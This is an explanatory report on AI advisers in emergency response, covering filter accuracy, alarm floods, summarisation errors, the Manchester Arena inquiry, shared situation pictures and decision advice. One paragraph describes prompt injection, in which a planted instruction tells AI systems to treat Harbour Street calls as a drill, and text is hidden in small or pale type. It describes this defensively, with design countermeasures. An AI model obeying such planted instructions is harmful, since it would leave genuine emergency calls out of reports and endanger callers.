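| Stage | Real emergencies | Other reports | Share that are real |
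|---|---|---|---|
| All reports | 20 | 9,980 | 0.2% |
| After the filter | 19 | about 100 | 16% |
| After an independent second check | about 17 | about 5 | 77% |
| After a second check that repeats half of the filter's false alarms | about 17 | about 52 | 25% |

Using the second check to filter out flags may not be worthwhile here. If each flag takes three minutes to read, a person needs about six hours to read all 119. The second check saves about five of those hours but misses two emergencies. An agency that has someone available to read every flag would do better to use the second check to put the most likely emergencies first, and still have that person read the rest.

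The share of flags that are correct also depends on how many reports are real, which varies from day to day. If 200 of the 10,000 reports were real, the same filter would catch 190 of them and wrongly flag 98 others, so 66 per cent of its flags would be correct. A buyer can therefore learn little about how many false alarms staff will face from a supplier's claim that its filter is 95 per cent accurate. The buyer also needs the false-alarm rate and an estimate of how many reports are real.

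The emergency that the filter missed is even harder to find, because it is somewhere among 9,881 unflagged reports. A random sample of 100 has about a 1 per cent chance of including it. Hourly samples are good for finding common mistakes, such as a type of report that the adviser regularly mislabels, but they will seldom find a rare one. An agency can learn more by checking its ambulance and fire records afterwards for emergencies that the filter did not flag.

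### Two checks with the same blind spot

The 77 per cent figure holds only if the two checks are independent, meaning that the second is equally likely to make a mistake whether or not the first has made one.

Checks that share a source are not independent, because an error in the source can mislead all of them. Suppose a caller says "there's nobody inside" and the transcription software writes "there's somebody inside". Several models could read that transcript and all agree that somebody needs rescuing. Checks that share a model have a similar problem. If one copy of a model mistakes a joke for a threat, a second copy with different instructions will probably do the same. Models from different companies may differ more, but they have learned from much of the same text, so an agency should measure how often they fail on the same reports.

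The last row of the table shows the result if half of the false alarms come from a mistake that both checks make. The second check lets through all of those false alarms and 5 per cent of the others, so only a quarter of the remaining flags are right. Staff who believe that two separate checks have confirmed each flag will probably trust the flags far more than this accuracy justifies. Calling the witness back, reading a river gauge or having a clerk listen to the original recording gives better protection, because each can show that the transcript is wrong.

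Researchers also use models to check models. In *A benchmark for evaluating crisis information generation capabilities in LLMs*, Han, An and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4.0 to write 4,820 questions about crises, which people then reviewed, and to score the answers of eight language models. On a sample of 80 items, its scores had a correlation of 0.514 with those of human evaluators, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The researchers considered this good enough to replace human scoring, but the agreement is only moderate, and a model that both writes the questions and scores the answers may overlook the same things in both tasks. The models tested are now out of date, and the questions asked for advice on handling crises, so the scores are weak evidence of how faithfully a current model summarises reports.

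### Alarm floods

Even correct alerts are of little use if they arrive faster than people can deal with them. Engineers call this an alarm flood.

On 24 July 1994, an electrical storm disrupted the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. While staff tried to steady the plant, one valve stayed shut although the control system showed it as open. Liquid kept flowing into a vessel with no way out, then overflowed into the system that carries waste gas to be burned at the flare. A corroded pipe broke, and about 20 tonnes of flammable hydrocarbons escaped and exploded. *Why is alarm management an issue?*, a page from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), describes a barrage of alarms that lasted for the five hours before the accident. HSE investigators found that the two operators had to deal with 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes, about one every two and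 a half seconds, which was too many for anyone to work out from them that a single vessel was overfilling.

Control systems usually end up with too many alarms through many small decisions to add one more. ABB's *Alarm Management* (2021), a presentation by an engineering company, explains that until the 1970s each alarm took up panel space and engineers' time, so somebody had to justify it. In a modern control system, an engineer can add one with a click. An AI adviser makes adding alerts even easier, because it can write a new one about any message it reads.

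Industry later set limits based on what an operator can manage. The Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA) first published its guide in 1999, and the fourth edition is *Alarm Systems* (2024). The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), guidance from the Institution of Chemical Engineers, summarises the main limits. In steady conditions, each operator's console should produce an average of about one alarm every ten minutes, because the operator needs roughly that long to assess the problem, act and see the reading recover. During an upset, it should produce no more than ten in any ten minutes. An alarm flood begins when the rate exceeds ten in ten minutes and ends when the rate falls below five. The plant should spend less than 1 per cent of its time in a flood, and only about 5 per cent of alarms should have high priority.

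By that measure, the Milford Haven operators received alarms at about 25 times the maximum rate. ABB also reports that a gas plant in Egypt cut its alarms from 400 to eight every ten minutes and its unplanned shutdowns from 25 to six a year. This is only weak evidence that the alarms caused the shutdowns, because ABB led the project and sells such work, and other changes at the plant may have contributed.

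The IChemE Safety Centre wrote these limits for large plants with a central control room and advises other industries to adjust them, but they are still a useful starting point for an emergency centre. In the earlier example, 119 flags a day come to slightly fewer than one every ten minutes, which is manageable. But if half of them arrive in the two hours after a storm hits, staff will face about five every ten minutes. One reader who needs three minutes for each flag would have 20 waiting by the end.

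An agency can prepare by arranging for a second reader to start when the queue reaches an agreed length. It can also have the adviser group alerts about the same incident, and it can list minor alerts silently. HSE also says that every alarm should have a defined response, so an alert that calls for no action belongs in the log. Raising the filter's threshold will also shorten the queue but exclude some real cases. The commander should make that choice openly, and the software should never make it automatically at busy times.

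### Errors that language models add

A language model can introduce errors into accurate reports. Because it produces likely text, it may fill a gap in a report with a plausible detail, such as a number of casualties that nobody gave. It can also reverse or replace facts in the original. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), which tests five models, records examples from summaries of a research paper. One model named the wrong system as the closest to human-written summaries. Another replaced the name of a fact-checking method, FaStFact, with the similar name FactCheck. In a flood, the same kinds of error could name the wrong bank of the river as safe or change Station Road to Station Street, in a sentence that still reads well.

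One remedy is to require a report number after every statement. Ordinary software can then check that the report exists and that any names, figures and quoted words appear in it. This will catch an invented casualty figure, but it may miss a statement that reverses the report's meaning, because such a statement can contain all the right words. A person still has to open the original report for any statement that could change a decision.

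Summaries also lose qualifiers. A neighbour says, "I think there might be two people in there, but I haven't seen them since this morning." The first summary might become "two people possibly inside" and the next "two people inside". The commander would then be told something that nobody reported. It can be just as harmful to shorten "no casualties found yet" to "no casualties". The agency can store the source's grade and level of certainty in separate fields that the model cannot edit, and have the adviser write every summary from the original reports instead of from an earlier summary.

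Other statements were once true but are now out of date. If ten messages say that a hospital is accepting patients and a later one says that it is full, a model may repeat the older statement because it appears more often. It may also draw on its training data and recommend a shelter that closed last year. Each entry therefore needs the time of the observation and a renewal deadline, after which the software marks it as expired. Addresses and telephone numbers should come from a current directory, never from the model's training data.

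Planting instructions in reports is a deliberate attack called prompt injection. A language model receives both its instructions and the incoming reports as text, and has no dependable way to tell them apart. Someone could post an instruction for AI systems to treat all calls from Harbour Street as part of a drill. A dispatcher would find this suspicious, but a model might follow it and leave genuine calls out of the summary. An attacker can also hide instructions in a document by making the text too small or pale for people to notice.

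A filter for known phrases will stop crude attempts, but attackers can reword their instructions. A safer design limits the damage a misled model can do. The adviser processes each outside message separately, so an instruction in one is less likely to affect how it handles the others. It cannot delete reports or send messages. Ordinary software counts how many reports arrive and how many the summary accounts for. If 40 calls came from Harbour Street and the summary accounts for none of them, staff will see the difference even if the text looks complete.

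### Uses and tests so far

The US Department of Energy has used an AI tool from the company Dataminr to monitor incidents since January 2025, according to *Energy Department offloads some emergency operations to AI*, an article on the government technology news site FedScoop. The tool provides information about incidents near the department's sites, including those of the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after American nuclear weapons. The department claims that the tool speeds up reporting and replaces a large team that would otherwise have to develop such a service. Stephen Weymouth, a professor at Georgetown University, interpreted this as a substitute for building a comparable system in-house. The headline seems to exaggerate, since supplying information is a much smaller role than running emergency operations.

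The department published the entry in its 2025 list of AI uses, which complies with federal memorandum M-25-21, according to the Department of Energy's *DOE AI Use Case Inventory*. FedScoop found no information in the entry about how the department reduces the tool's risks, and reported no accuracy figures. The case is good evidence that a federal agency finds such monitoring useful enough to deploy, but it doesn't show how many incidents the tool misses or how many false alerts staff have to read.

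Tests offer more detail than this, but under easier conditions. In *Potential of LLMs in Supporting Call-taking Processes of Emergency Dispatch Centers*, Franke, Reuter-Oppermann and Mentler (2026) asked GPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to classify transcripts of emergency calls by how critical they were. The models used the ABCDE scheme, which medical staff use to check a patient's airway, breathing, circulation, disability (mainly consciousness) and exposure. Both models performed well without detailed guidelines, and well-designed guidelines could significantly improve their results. This suggests that an agency should write down its local rules before it pays for a more specialised product. Franke and colleagues still advised dispatch centres to consider carefully whether using such models is justified.

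*A Bounded Coordination-Support Capability for Multi-Party Settings* (Grünert, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2026) describes a more detailed test, using firefighters' radio traffic. It studied a dashboard that shows a fire commander which tasks crews have received and finished. The list of tasks comes from standard procedures, and people can override any update, so the model only has to follow the radio messages and propose changes. The test used five invented fires with 102 messages in German and 15 tasks, such as searching a building or cooling gas cylinders. GPT-5.2 reread the growing transcript after each message, and the researchers repeated the whole test 12 times.

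The model correctly judged whether a crew had received a task about 98 per cent of the time, and whether the task was complete about as often. Removing the speakers' names and the breaks between messages made almost no difference, which is useful because software finds it hard to identify speakers on a noisy radio channel. The model scored lower, at about 87 per cent, on naming the responsible crew. Most of these errors came from recognising an assignment too late, and the scoring method also gave zero for moments when no crew yet had a task.

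Two weaknesses would matter more to a commander. The model was less good at recording the result of a task, such as what a search had found. It also got the final status of one task in 15 wrong when it read the full transcripts. When it followed the messages one by one, it missed no completions and gave almost the same final answers, so the error was probably an unfinished task marked as complete. If that task were a search, the commander might send the crew elsewhere while somebody was still inside. A dashboard should show the radio message behind every completed task and prompt the commander to confirm that the task is done.

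Real radio traffic will probably be harder to follow than the test messages, which were clean text without the interruptions, static and misheard words of a real fire. GPT-5.4 wrote and validated the scenarios, through 12 rounds of revision, so the test may contain mainly radio traffic that a closely related model can easily follow. Grünert and colleagues accept that their evidence is narrow. Firefighters who saw a prototype also liked the idea of seeing how long a task had been open and how long a crew had been silent. Once somebody has logged the task or the last message, a timer can provide much of this without a language model.

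To write situation reports, the regular summaries that aid organisations share during a disaster, the adviser must combine many longer documents. *A Large-Language-Model Framework for Automated Humanitarian Situation Reporting* (2025) describes a system that wrote such reports on 13 humanitarian events from more than 1,100 documents. Five humanitarian experts evaluated it, and its developers claim high factual accuracy. They also conclude that it can work autonomously, but an evaluation by five people is too small to support that. The cost of running the system limited its use in real time, so it may suit a daily summary better than the first hour of a flood.

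*Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (2026) evaluates situation reports written by language models against reports written by people. A report can look complete without being grounded in its sources if, for example, it covers every expected topic but omits the dates of its figures and the organisations that supplied them. A reader who checks only for missing topics would not notice the omission, and the commander would not know whom to ring with a question. An agency can require a time and a named source for every line, and have the software return any draft that lacks them before it reaches the planning officer.

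## Keeping one situation picture across organisations

Even a carefully checked flood summary may reflect only one agency's account. The police, the ambulance service and the council each take their own calls, keep their own logs and brief their own commanders, so they can act on different versions of the same event without realising it. To work together, they need a situation picture, which is an account, agreed and shared by everyone in the response, of what they know, what they don't know and what they are doing.

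### The METHANE report

In Britain, the first crews to reach an incident send their control room a METHANE message. The format belongs to the Joint Emergency Services Interoperability Principles (JESIP), a national scheme for getting police, fire and ambulance services to work together. JESIP's *M/ETHANE* explains the seven letters:

- **Major incident.** The sender answers yes or no. An event may be a major incident for the ambulance service but not for the police. If the answer is no, the message becomes ETHANE, and the sender reviews the answer as the event develops.
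- **Exact location.** This means street names, landmarks, building numbers and postcodes, or coordinates if the sender's organisation uses them.
- **Type of incident.** Examples are an explosion, a road collision or a collapsed building.
- **Hazards.** The sender lists those present, those suspected and those that could still arise.
- **Access.** This covers safe routes in, the rendezvous point where vehicles should gather, and routes out, since ambulances have to leave again with patients.
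- **Number of casualties.** The sender adds how badly hurt they are, if possible. JESIP's *METHANE* (2021), a poster, recommends an agreed scale, such as P1, P2, P3 and dead.
- **Emergency services.** The sender lists which services are there and which others the incident needs.

The first message will usually have gaps, which later messages fill. JESIP's *Control Room METHANE Quick Reference Guide* (2016) includes a form that also records the caller's name, organisation and telephone number, and which organisation declared a major incident and when, so the control room knows where the report came from. An AI adviser could sort a spoken radio message into the seven METHANE fields and leave a field empty if the speaker gave nothing for it, so that someone knows to ask.

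The message goes to the sender's own control room, where someone still has to pass it on. The College of Policing's September 2026 guidance, *METHANE*, tells responders and control room staff to keep these records up to date and share all relevant information with the other agencies.

### The national picture

COBR's situation cell maintains a shared picture called the Commonly Recognised Information Picture (CRIP). It covers the scene of the emergency and its wider effects, with facts and figures, the main developments and decisions, trends, and upcoming decisions. Staff show it on screens in COBR, present it at the start of key meetings and share it as far as possible with others in the response.

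The National Situation Centre, a team within the situation cell, collects figures from departments through named data liaison officers, monitors open sources and produces maps, snapshots and dashboards. The UK government distinguishes three parts of situational awareness: knowing what has happened, understanding what it means, and anticipating what comes next. A dashboard of hospital admissions mostly helps with the first, and people still have to work out the other two.

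The situation cell must also check the information it receives and challenge departments whose reports do not fit planning assumptions. This can catch errors such as a misplaced decimal point. But one reason to activate COBR is that an event is very different from what planners assumed, so a surprising report may be the most valuable one of the day. A challenge should lead to a telephone call to the source, and nobody should alter the figure before that call.

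The CRIP is reissued between COBR meetings, and each meeting also produces a list of agreed actions and a set of minutes. The secretariat often displays the actions live in the room and issues them very soon afterwards. The minutes record the main points and the chair's summing-up, but the secretariat does not circulate them to those who attended. An adviser that automatically sent everyone a transcript would create a rival record, in which a minister's passing remark might look like an instruction, so the secretariat should decide which machine-written notes to circulate.

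A software company can use a simpler arrangement. It opens one chat channel for the incident, where the scribe can follow everything, and the communications lead sends updates at fixed intervals, perhaps every 30 minutes, even when nothing has changed. Colleagues then know when to expect news and have less reason to interrupt the engineers. This is easier for a company because one employer can order everybody into the same channel, while nobody has that authority over three emergency services.

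### Manchester Arena, 22 May 2017

At about 10:31 p.m. a suicide bomber attacked people leaving a concert at the Manchester Arena and killed 22 of them. The Manchester Arena Inquiry (2022) found that the response started well. Armed police quickly established that there were no gunmen in the City Room, the area outside the arena doors where the bomb had exploded, and guarded its entrances. Medical help should then have followed quickly, but only one paramedic reached the room in the first 44 minutes, and only three worked there in all. Police officers, arena staff and members of the public carried the injured out on advertising hoardings, crowd barriers and tables. Firefighters, who had proper stretchers, arrived two hours and six minutes after the attack, according to the Jersey Evening Post's *Manchester Arena Inquiry examines emergency response to suicide bombing* (2021).

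Each service chose its own place to gather. At 10:43 the British Transport Police, who patrol the railway, chose a car park near the arena. Nobody turned up, and they abandoned it nearly 30 minutes later, as This Is Lancashire's *First hour Arena blast absolute chaos says BTP inspector* reported from the hearings. The ambulance service was sending its crews to Manchester Central Fire Station. Meanwhile, a fire officer had told fire crews to gather at a different station, about three miles from the arena. An engine left Manchester Central, where the ambulances were gathering, and had reached the other station by 10:54.

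Ambulance staff also gave their control room conflicting instructions. At 10:50 the first paramedic at the scene told the control room to send every ambulance to Hunts Bank, beside the arena. The Manchester Arena Inquiry chronology records that in the same minute a senior colleague told it to keep the fire station as the rendezvous point. The control room sent all vehicles to Hunts Bank at 11:00. Six ambulances left the fire station at 11:06 and began arriving two minutes later, which was 18 minutes after the paramedic's request.

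At 10:47 Inspector Dale Sexton, who was running the Greater Manchester Police response, declared Operation Plato, the prepared response to a roaming armed terrorist. Sir John considered the declaration correct, although it was based on mistaken reports of gunshots, according to Police Professional's *Police inspector in charge of bombing response ‘overburdened by number of tasks’* (2022). But Sexton, who had far too much to do, failed to tell the other emergency services. The British Transport Police could not reach him. Their control room had no direct line to the other services, so staff dialled 999 and queued with the public, The Independent reported.

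The services did not share their declarations of a major incident properly. The transport police declared one at 10:39 p.m. and told the North West Ambulance Service (NWAS) two minutes later. NWAS declared its own at 10:45 p.m., but has admitted that it failed to share its declarations or its reports from the scene. Greater Manchester Police did not declare one until nearly 1 a.m.

The fire officer chose the distant station at 10:40, seven minutes before Operation Plato was declared, so the declaration cannot explain the first decision to keep firefighters away. The Jersey Evening Post report, which attributed their absence to Operation Plato, predates the findings.

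People in the City Room already had the most useful information. The police commander, the armed officers and the paramedic there all thought the room was safe enough for rescuers without special protection, but nobody outside asked them. At 11:15, 44 minutes after the attack, the ambulance service's tactical commander had reached police headquarters, and a police commander told her in person that this was not a shooting.

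Sir John concluded that John Atkinson would probably have survived if the response had been better, and that there was a remote possibility of saving Saffie-Rose Roussos. He found that nobody could have saved the other 20 people who died. These conclusions concern the whole response, and no one can say how much difference better communication alone would have made.

### What software could have changed

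The table judges, with hindsight, whether a tool that drafts, compares and translates messages could have helped with each failure.

| Failure | Could an adviser have helped? |
|---|---|
| Services chose different places to gather | Yes, if it could read all their logs |
| The ambulance control room received two conflicting instructions | Yes, by showing them side by side |
| Nobody passed on Operation Plato | Partly, by drafting the notice and reminding someone to send it |
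| Few people noticed that the firefighters were missing | Yes, though a paper checklist could do this too |
| Transport police had to queue on 999 | No, they needed a direct line |
| Nobody asked the people in the City Room about the risk | Partly, by prompting the question |
| Commanders did not meet at the scene | No |
| Callers wrongly reported gunshots | No, and a confident summary could have made it worse |

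Most of the useful entries are possible only if the services connected their logs beforehand. An adviser that could read only the fire service's log could not have reported where the ambulances were going. The RAND researchers found few products that help several organisations work together, so an agency should not assume that it can buy one that connects its logs with other services' logs.

The services divide a dangerous scene into hot, warm and cold zones, and Sir John recommended that they all use the same terms with the same meanings. Software that converted one service's wording into another's would have been of limited help, because it would hide disagreements about what the terms mean. If the police and the ambulance service disagree about who may enter a warm zone, for example, a commander might discover it only when a crew refuses to go in.

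The services already had a written method for working together in 2017, and staff were supposed to have trained in it. Sir John noted that the method had also failed in earlier incidents. A new tool that people rarely practise with would probably fail in the same way. Sir John's recommendations, none of which needs AI, included a hotline to the police duty officer, exercises in keeping radio contact, and a control room operator to act as the fire service's single point of contact. In Greater Manchester Fire and Rescue Service's *Statement from Chief Fire Officer Dave Russel on the Manchester Arena Inquiry*, Russel accepted that his crews had been too late. He said the service had since changed and had tested the changes in many major incidents, but this is the service's own account.

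### Four jobs for the adviser

Each time a commander decides something, the adviser can draft a log entry with the time, the reason and the version of the situation picture the commander was using. The commander or a scribe confirms it. Sir John recommended giving commanders a way to record what they say, hear and see, and staff could later check the entries against these recordings. He also wanted the fire control room to keep key information in one place, so the adviser should write to the existing log instead of starting another.

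**Flagging contradictions.** When two agencies' statements conflict, the adviser shows them together, with their sources and times. A person, not the adviser, finds out which is right. A difference in rendezvous points deserves an immediate alert, but a small difference in the number of sandbags can wait for the next meeting. Alerting people immediately to every contradiction would create another alarm flood.

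Each request needs an owner and a deadline so that staff can track whether it has been answered. Recording separately whether the other agency has received it, agreed to it and done it also helps, because a delivered message may still be unread in a busy control room. An ordinary timer can track the deadlines. The language model is useful for finding requests inside longer messages, such as a hospital's request for a generator in the last line of a report.

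The adviser can adapt one approved account for different readers. A minister may need three sentences, while a fire crew may need only the access route and the hazards. A neighbouring country's rescue team may need the same route and hazard information in its own language. Each copy goes through the same software checks as any other summary and keeps the version number of its source. A person who reads the language checks any translation that could affect safety. Messages to residents need a separate approval.

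Google's *Accelerating incident response using generative AI* (2024) describes how the company's staff used a language model to help summarise possible data incidents. Google estimated that a thorough summary could take a person nearly an hour, and more complex messages could take several hours. With the model, staff wrote summaries 51 per cent faster, and Google claimed that the quality also improved. If this means 51 per cent less time, a summary that once took an hour would take about half an hour.

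A later study, *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response* (2025), had less encouraging results for letting the model work alone. Kramer, Rosique and colleagues, most of them at Google, worked with 18 security analysts and 50 real incidents. The model's summaries left out critical details in 35 per cent of cases and added inaccuracies in 42 per cent. Some summaries may have done both, so between 42 and 77 per cent had at least one of these faults. Current models may do better, but saving half an hour on drafting is of little use if the checker needs that long to find what is missing.

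Google has since used AI elsewhere in its security work. TechInformed's *Google's SOC agent cuts alert review from 30 minutes to 60 seconds* describes a system for security operations centres, where staff watch for attacks on computer networks. Reviewing an alert is a different task from writing an account that several organisations will rely on, and faster reviews are not necessarily accurate.

### Conflicting pictures and false confirmation

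If every agency buys its own adviser, each tool may produce a different picture. One may include messages up to 2 p.m. and another up to 2:20. They may also count different things under the same name. The Inquiry's report on Manchester quotes a police estimate of 940 surviving victims, of whom 237 had physical injuries and 111 needed hospital treatment. Jacques (2022), in *Inquiry criticises failures of emergency services on night of Manchester bombing*, put the number of injured at more than 1,000. A hospital manager planning beds and an official planning long-term support need different figures. If a tool labels one of these figures "casualties" without defining the term, somebody will use it for the wrong purpose.

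Agencies can agree on definitions in advance and give each line of the picture one owner, normally the service with the most direct knowledge of it. Sir John similarly proposed that, in decisions about risk, services should have a good reason for rejecting the assessment of a service that understands the danger better. At Manchester, the police commander inside the City Room would have owned the line on whether it was safe.

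Giving every agency the same tool would reduce these differences, but the agencies would then share its errors. Suppose the model transcribes a slamming door on an emergency call as "shots". The police and ambulance advisers both run this model on the same recording, so both report shots, and each service then hears that the other has "confirmed" them. A commander would see two organisations agreeing, although both reports came from one mistake about one recording.

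Agreement between agencies' AI tools can be misleading. In an invented example, three agencies each use a tool that misreads one call in 20. If the tools make their mistakes independently, all three will misread the same call only once in 8,000. If they use the same model and recording, they may all misread it once in 20, and three matching reports would then be no stronger evidence than one.

Agencies can guard against this by sharing the original report's number along with the conclusion. The software can then count how many separate observations support a statement and show, for example, "two agencies, one source". A service should also never count its own statement as confirmation when another service sends it back in different words.

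### Correcting and recalling a wrong statement

In the invented flood at Station Road, the council's version 6 says it is unconfirmed whether the bridge has collapsed. The ambulance service's adviser shortens this to "Station Road bridge down", and a dispatcher sends ambulances the long way round, adding 12 minutes to each journey. At 3:20 p.m. an engineer reports that the bridge is sound and the road is clear. The council updates its line in version 7, but the ambulance crews are still working from the shortened copy.

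To prevent this, the agencies could agree on the following procedure before an emergency.

1. **Number every version.** Each version shows when staff issued it and the time of its newest information. Every line has its own number, its source and a named owner.
2. **Record who has received what.** Sir John recommended that fire control staff establish when a person last received information before updating them. The adviser can keep this list and show what has changed since.
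3. **Mark a doubtful line immediately.** Any responder may challenge a line. The software labels it "disputed" but leaves it visible, and nobody has to prove the error first.
4. **Let the owner decide.** The owner corrects, withdraws or keeps the line. If the owner does not reply within an agreed time, the line stays disputed and the matter goes to the owner's deputy.
5. **Send a separate recall notice.** It gives the wrong words, the correct ones or "unknown", and the time of the change. People who receive a complete new version may miss one altered line.
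6. **Get a reply from every recipient.** The adviser traces the line through shortened and translated copies and lists everyone who has not replied. Staff first telephone those whose crews could be in danger.
7. **Review the decisions that relied on it.** The adviser searches the log for them, and the person who made each decision chooses whether to change it.
8. **Keep the withdrawn version.** The log shows who withdrew it, when and why, but the adviser never drafts from it.

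In the flood, an ambulance supervisor would get a call soon after 3:20 and could reopen the direct route. The same procedure would make it easier to find out why the adviser had shortened "unconfirmed collapse" to "down".

A wrong statement can also outlast the emergency. After the Manchester attack, the chief constable told Lord Kerslake, who led a review of the response, that the police could demonstrate that Sexton had notified the other services of Operation Plato, but Sexton had not done so. Sir John accepted that the chief constable was repeating what others had told him, but found it difficult to understand how this had happened on such a crucial point. A rule that every statement must carry its source would have required someone to produce the log entry for that notification, and no such entry existed.

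## Preparing forecasts and options for the decision-maker

If the agencies' shared picture of an emergency shows a river rising towards a care home, the official who can order an evacuation also needs to know how long the move would take, what could go wrong and when it will be too late to start. An AI adviser can draft this advice within minutes, but the official can use it only if it suits the way people make decisions under pressure.

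### The Joint Decision Model

JESIP, the scheme behind the METHANE message, also teaches British police, fire and ambulance commanders a common method for reaching decisions together. Its Joint Decision Model has five steps, arranged in a circle:

1. **Gather information and intelligence.** The commanders pool what each service knows.
2. **Assess risks and develop a working strategy.** They agree on the dangers to the public and their own crews, and on what they are trying to achieve.
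3. **Consider powers, policies and procedures.** They check what the law allows and what existing plans recommend.
4. **Identify options and contingencies.** They ask whether each option serves the strategy, whether they have the people and equipment for it, and whether it is lawful and morally defensible. They also plan what to do if it fails.
5. **Take action and review what happened.** The result is new information, so the circle starts again.

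Before acting, the commanders ask themselves why they are doing this, what they think will happen, and whether the benefit justifies the risk.

An AI adviser can help gather information faster, find the relevant page of a long flood plan and list options that tired people have overlooked. The commander must decide how much danger is acceptable, because the commander has to answer for sending a crew into a building. If a draft goes straight from the reports to a recommendation, the commander can't tell whether anyone assessed the risks or checked the law. An agency can prevent this by requiring the adviser to state, for each option, the aim, the main risks and the legal power to act.

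### A one-page format for advice

The table shows how such advice could fit on one page. The care home and all the numbers are invented.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Decision and deadline | Whether to move the 38 residents of Mill Lane care home. The official with the power to order it must decide by 5:30 p.m. The move takes three hours, and water could cover the only road from 9:00. |
| What is known | The river was at 3.1 metres at 3:40 p.m. Forecasters expect a peak of 3.7 to 4.2 metres around midnight. The road floods at 3.6 metres and the ground floor at 4.0. Nobody has tested the home's generator. |
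| Option A: move everyone | Likely result: all residents reach a rest centre by 8:30. Worst case: a frail resident dies during the move. |
| Option B: move the nine residents who need electrical equipment and take the other 29 upstairs | Likely result: the 29 stay dry but are cut off until morning. Worst case: one of them falls seriously ill and no boat can get through. |
| Option C: take everyone upstairs | Likely result: everyone stays dry but is cut off until morning. Worst case: the power fails and residents who need oxygen die. |
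| Recommendation and confidence | Option B. The chance of water entering the building is about 30 per cent. Confidence in that figure is moderate, because two gauges agree but the forecast depends on one rainfall model. |
| Strongest objection | Option B splits the care staff between two places on a night when the home is already short of them. |
| What would change the advice | Choose A if the forecast peak rises above 4.2 metres. Leave everyone where they are if it falls below 3.6. |

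The deadline comes from working backwards from 9:00, with half an hour to spare. Without the deadline, the official might wait for a better forecast at 7:00, which would come too late to use.

Each option should be one that a sensible person might choose. Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state, joked that officials liked to offer a choice between nuclear war, present policy and surrender. A language model can also leave only one real choice if it adds two weak options to meet a requirement for three. If only two real options exist, the page should show only those two.

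Forecasts need numbers because people interpret words differently. In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". When Sherman Kent, one of the analysts responsible, asked his colleagues what odds they meant, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent. The page also states the chance of an event separately from the confidence in that estimate. A 30 per cent chance based on decades of flood records deserves more trust than one based on a single model run.

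Giving the probability as a number also makes it easier to separate the adviser's analysis from the decision-maker's authority. Suppose a temporary barrier costs £20,000 and would prevent £200,000 of flood damage. If the barrier works, it is worth putting up whenever the chance of flooding is above 10 per cent, which is the cost divided by the loss. The adviser can estimate the chance, but somebody with authority has to decide how much each loss matters. That judgement is simple for a barrier but much harder when deciding whether to evacuate a care home, because someone could die whether the residents move or stay.

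People in a hurry are tempted to leave out the worst case. The Institute for Government's *Policy making in a crisis*, a guide for civil servants, describes a British pandemic loan scheme for businesses that was running within two weeks of being proposed. The government didn't assess the risk of fraud until after the launch, and the guide estimates the resulting cost at between £3.3 billion and £7.7 billion. An earlier assessment would not have prevented all of these losses, and a slower scheme might have let sound firms fail, but ministers would have known what risk they were taking.

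Someone who would have to carry out the advice is best placed to write the objection. When Britain's health secretary set a target of 100,000 Covid tests a day, officials concentrated on laboratory capacity and paid little attention to how anyone would collect the samples and return the results, according to the Institute for Government. A model asked to criticise its own advice will always produce an objection, but it may miss a practical problem like this, which the care home's night manager could point out in a two-minute call.

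### Experts who don't compare options

In the 1980s, the American psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues interviewed 26 experienced fire commanders and examined 156 of their decisions from difficult incidents. In about four-fifths of those decisions, the commander recognised a familiar kind of situation and thought of a workable plan almost immediately. He then imagined carrying it out, and if he saw a problem, he changed the plan or moved on to the next idea. The commanders seldom compared two plans side by side, although Klein had expected them to. Klein called their method recognition-primed decision-making.

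In one case, a lieutenant led his crew into a house to fight what seemed to be a simple kitchen fire. Spraying it with water had little effect, and the living room was hotter than he expected and strangely quiet. He ordered everyone out without knowing why, and soon afterwards the floor collapsed. The main fire was in a basement that he didn't know existed. From experience, he had sensed that the fire was not behaving like a kitchen fire.

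These are commanders' own memories of their decisions, and they may remember a confident decision differently if it ended badly. Klein later worked with Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist known for his research on errors of judgement, on the question of when to trust such intuition. They agreed that the situation must contain regular patterns and that the person must have had enough practice and feedback to learn them. Both conditions usually hold for house fires, but neither holds for a new virus, and a minister may face only one pandemic in a career.

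A fire commander with 30 seconds to decide therefore needs something shorter than a full page of options. It could give one course of action, the observations that support it, what the commander should see next if it is working, and a sign to stop. For the kitchen fire, it might say that the water should bring the flames down within a minute, and that if it does not, the crew should leave because the fire may be somewhere else. The full page is better for decisions that allow at least half an hour, or that nobody present has faced before.

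Klein also devised the premortem, which tests a single plan without comparing it to others. The team imagines that the plan has failed, and each person writes down why. The Institute for Government similarly suggests that civil servants imagine bad headlines six months later and work out which failures caused them. An AI adviser could add to the list, but team members should write their own reasons first so that the adviser's don't narrow their thinking.

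### SAGE and the Covid-19 Inquiry

Britain already has an influential adviser that cannot make decisions, the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE). SAGE brings experts together to advise COBR, usually under the government's chief scientific adviser. Its members change with the emergency, and ministers can reject its advice.

SAGE met in March 2011, after the accident at the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan, to consider whether British people in Tokyo were in danger. It worked out a reasonable worst case and concluded that radiation gave them no reason to leave. The Foreign Office weighed this conclusion against other concerns, including possible disruption to supplies, transport and power, and still told them to consider leaving.

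This worked less well during the Covid-19 pandemic. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's first report, published in July 2024 and covering the years of preparation, found that ministers had received too narrow a range of scientific opinion and policy options, and had not sufficiently challenged the advice they received. Advisers had too little freedom to express dissent, and groupthink often undermined their advice. The country had prepared mainly for influenza, and had planned far more for coping with the effects of a pandemic than for stopping its spread.

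The Inquiry's second report, in November 2025, examined decisions during the pandemic and praised the quality and speed of SAGE's work. But it found that the government had limited the value of SAGE's advice by failing to state clear objectives. Scientists can estimate how many infections a measure will prevent, but they can't say whether it is the right measure until the government explains what it wants to achieve. The Institute for Government, drawing on the Inquiry, also reports criticism that SAGE's modelling relied too heavily on uncertain assumptions and had limited ability to capture social behaviour or front-line experience.

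Ministers told the public they were "following the science". Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, told the Inquiry that this phrase had become a millstone round the scientists' necks. The phrase made a political choice sound like a scientific result, and it obscured the fact that SAGE did not assess what closing shops and schools would do to jobs or the economy. A minister who said "the AI recommended it" would create the same confusion.

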